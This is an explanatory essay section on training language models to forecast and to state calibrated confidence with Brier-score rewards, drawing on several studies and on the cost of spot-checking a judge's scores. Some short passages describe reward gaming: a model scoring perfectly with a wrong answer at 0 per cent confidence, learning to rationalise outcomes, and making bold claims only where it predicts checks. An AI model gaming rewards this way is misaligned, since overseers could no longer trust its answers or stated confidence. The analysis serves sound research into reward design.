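Rewarding forecasts by outcome can favour a bold forecast that every judge would have rejected, but the reward is noisy. If an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 80 gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 50 when the event happens and a worse one when it doesn't, so the worse forecast is rewarded one time in five. Over 100 such independent events, the forecaster who says 80 should finish about 9 points ahead, give or take 2.4. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise but does not remove a judge's bias.

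Training on outcomes has worked well for small models. The 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* matched or beat OpenAI's o1 in accuracy and was much better calibrated. Simulated trading on Polymarket using its forecasts returned over 10 per cent.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also let the model search for its own evidence during training, with filters to hide anything published too late. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions, with the Brier score as the reward. Its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On a variant of the Brier score, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, which is effectively a tie on 265 questions. The smaller model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

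Until recently, the best systems in forecasting tournaments combined general-purpose models with tools for gathering context and did not use such training, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, set out to replace the general-purpose models with ones trained to forecast.

Proper scoring rules can also train a model to state its confidence in ordinary answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that adding a Brier score to a reward for correctness improves accuracy and calibration. The Brier score would not be enough by itself, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0 per cent confidence.

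Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. A model that is right with probability p, and states p as its confidence, has an expected reward of p². If it assigns 60 per cent to Venus and 40 per cent to Mercury, its expected reward is 0.36 for "Venus, 60 per cent", 0.16 for "Mercury, 40 per cent" and 0.20 for "Venus, 100 per cent". The expected reward is highest when the model gives its most probable answer and states the probability it actually assigns to it.

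This reward removes the incentive to overstate confidence, but a developer who wanted specific answers would also have to reward informativeness, as Ellinger and Groh's rule does.

### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes often arrive too late to be useful for training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on live questions, using the negative Brier score as the reward once each question was settled, and the model's forecasts improved over eight days. This method is practical only for events that happen soon. *OpenForecaster* considers even a wait of a few weeks too slow. Developers can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened since the model's training data ended.

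Forecasting questions can be generated automatically from news reports, but *Curating the Future* found that training directly on them made the model worse, and that careful selection made them useful. Rewarding a model on a single outcome can also teach bad reasoning. If an unlikely event happens, the reward favours whichever argument predicted it, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that models may learn to rationalise outcomes in this way.

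Good habits learned on questions with known answers might carry over to other questions. *OpenForecaster* reports that training on forecasts also improved calibration on three tests of general knowledge and science. It also measured the logical consistency of predictions about 2025 to 2028, many of which nobody could yet check. Violations fell by 15 per cent on one overall measure and 4 per cent on another, but contradictions between a statement and its opposite increased by 46 and 37 per cent. Consistency is also a weak substitute for accuracy, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

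Much of the work that developers most want to oversee, such as a long research argument or advice about a distant risk, has no outcome to check it against. In a few cases, someone may still be able to establish the truth with a lot of effort. Consider again the rational judge who put a bold claim at 17 per cent and a moderate one at 86, and a writer who knows that the bold claim is true and the moderate one false. Suppose the developer sometimes checks the facts and, when it does, replaces the judge's score with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The writer can expect a higher reward for the bold claim only if the chance of a check is above about 41 per cent.

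If the developer can check only 5 per cent of answers, the reward for a true claim that is checked would have to be about 13 instead of 1. Such rare and large rewards would make training much noisier. The developer would also have to pick at random which answers to check, because if the model could predict them, training would encourage it to make bold claims only in those answers.
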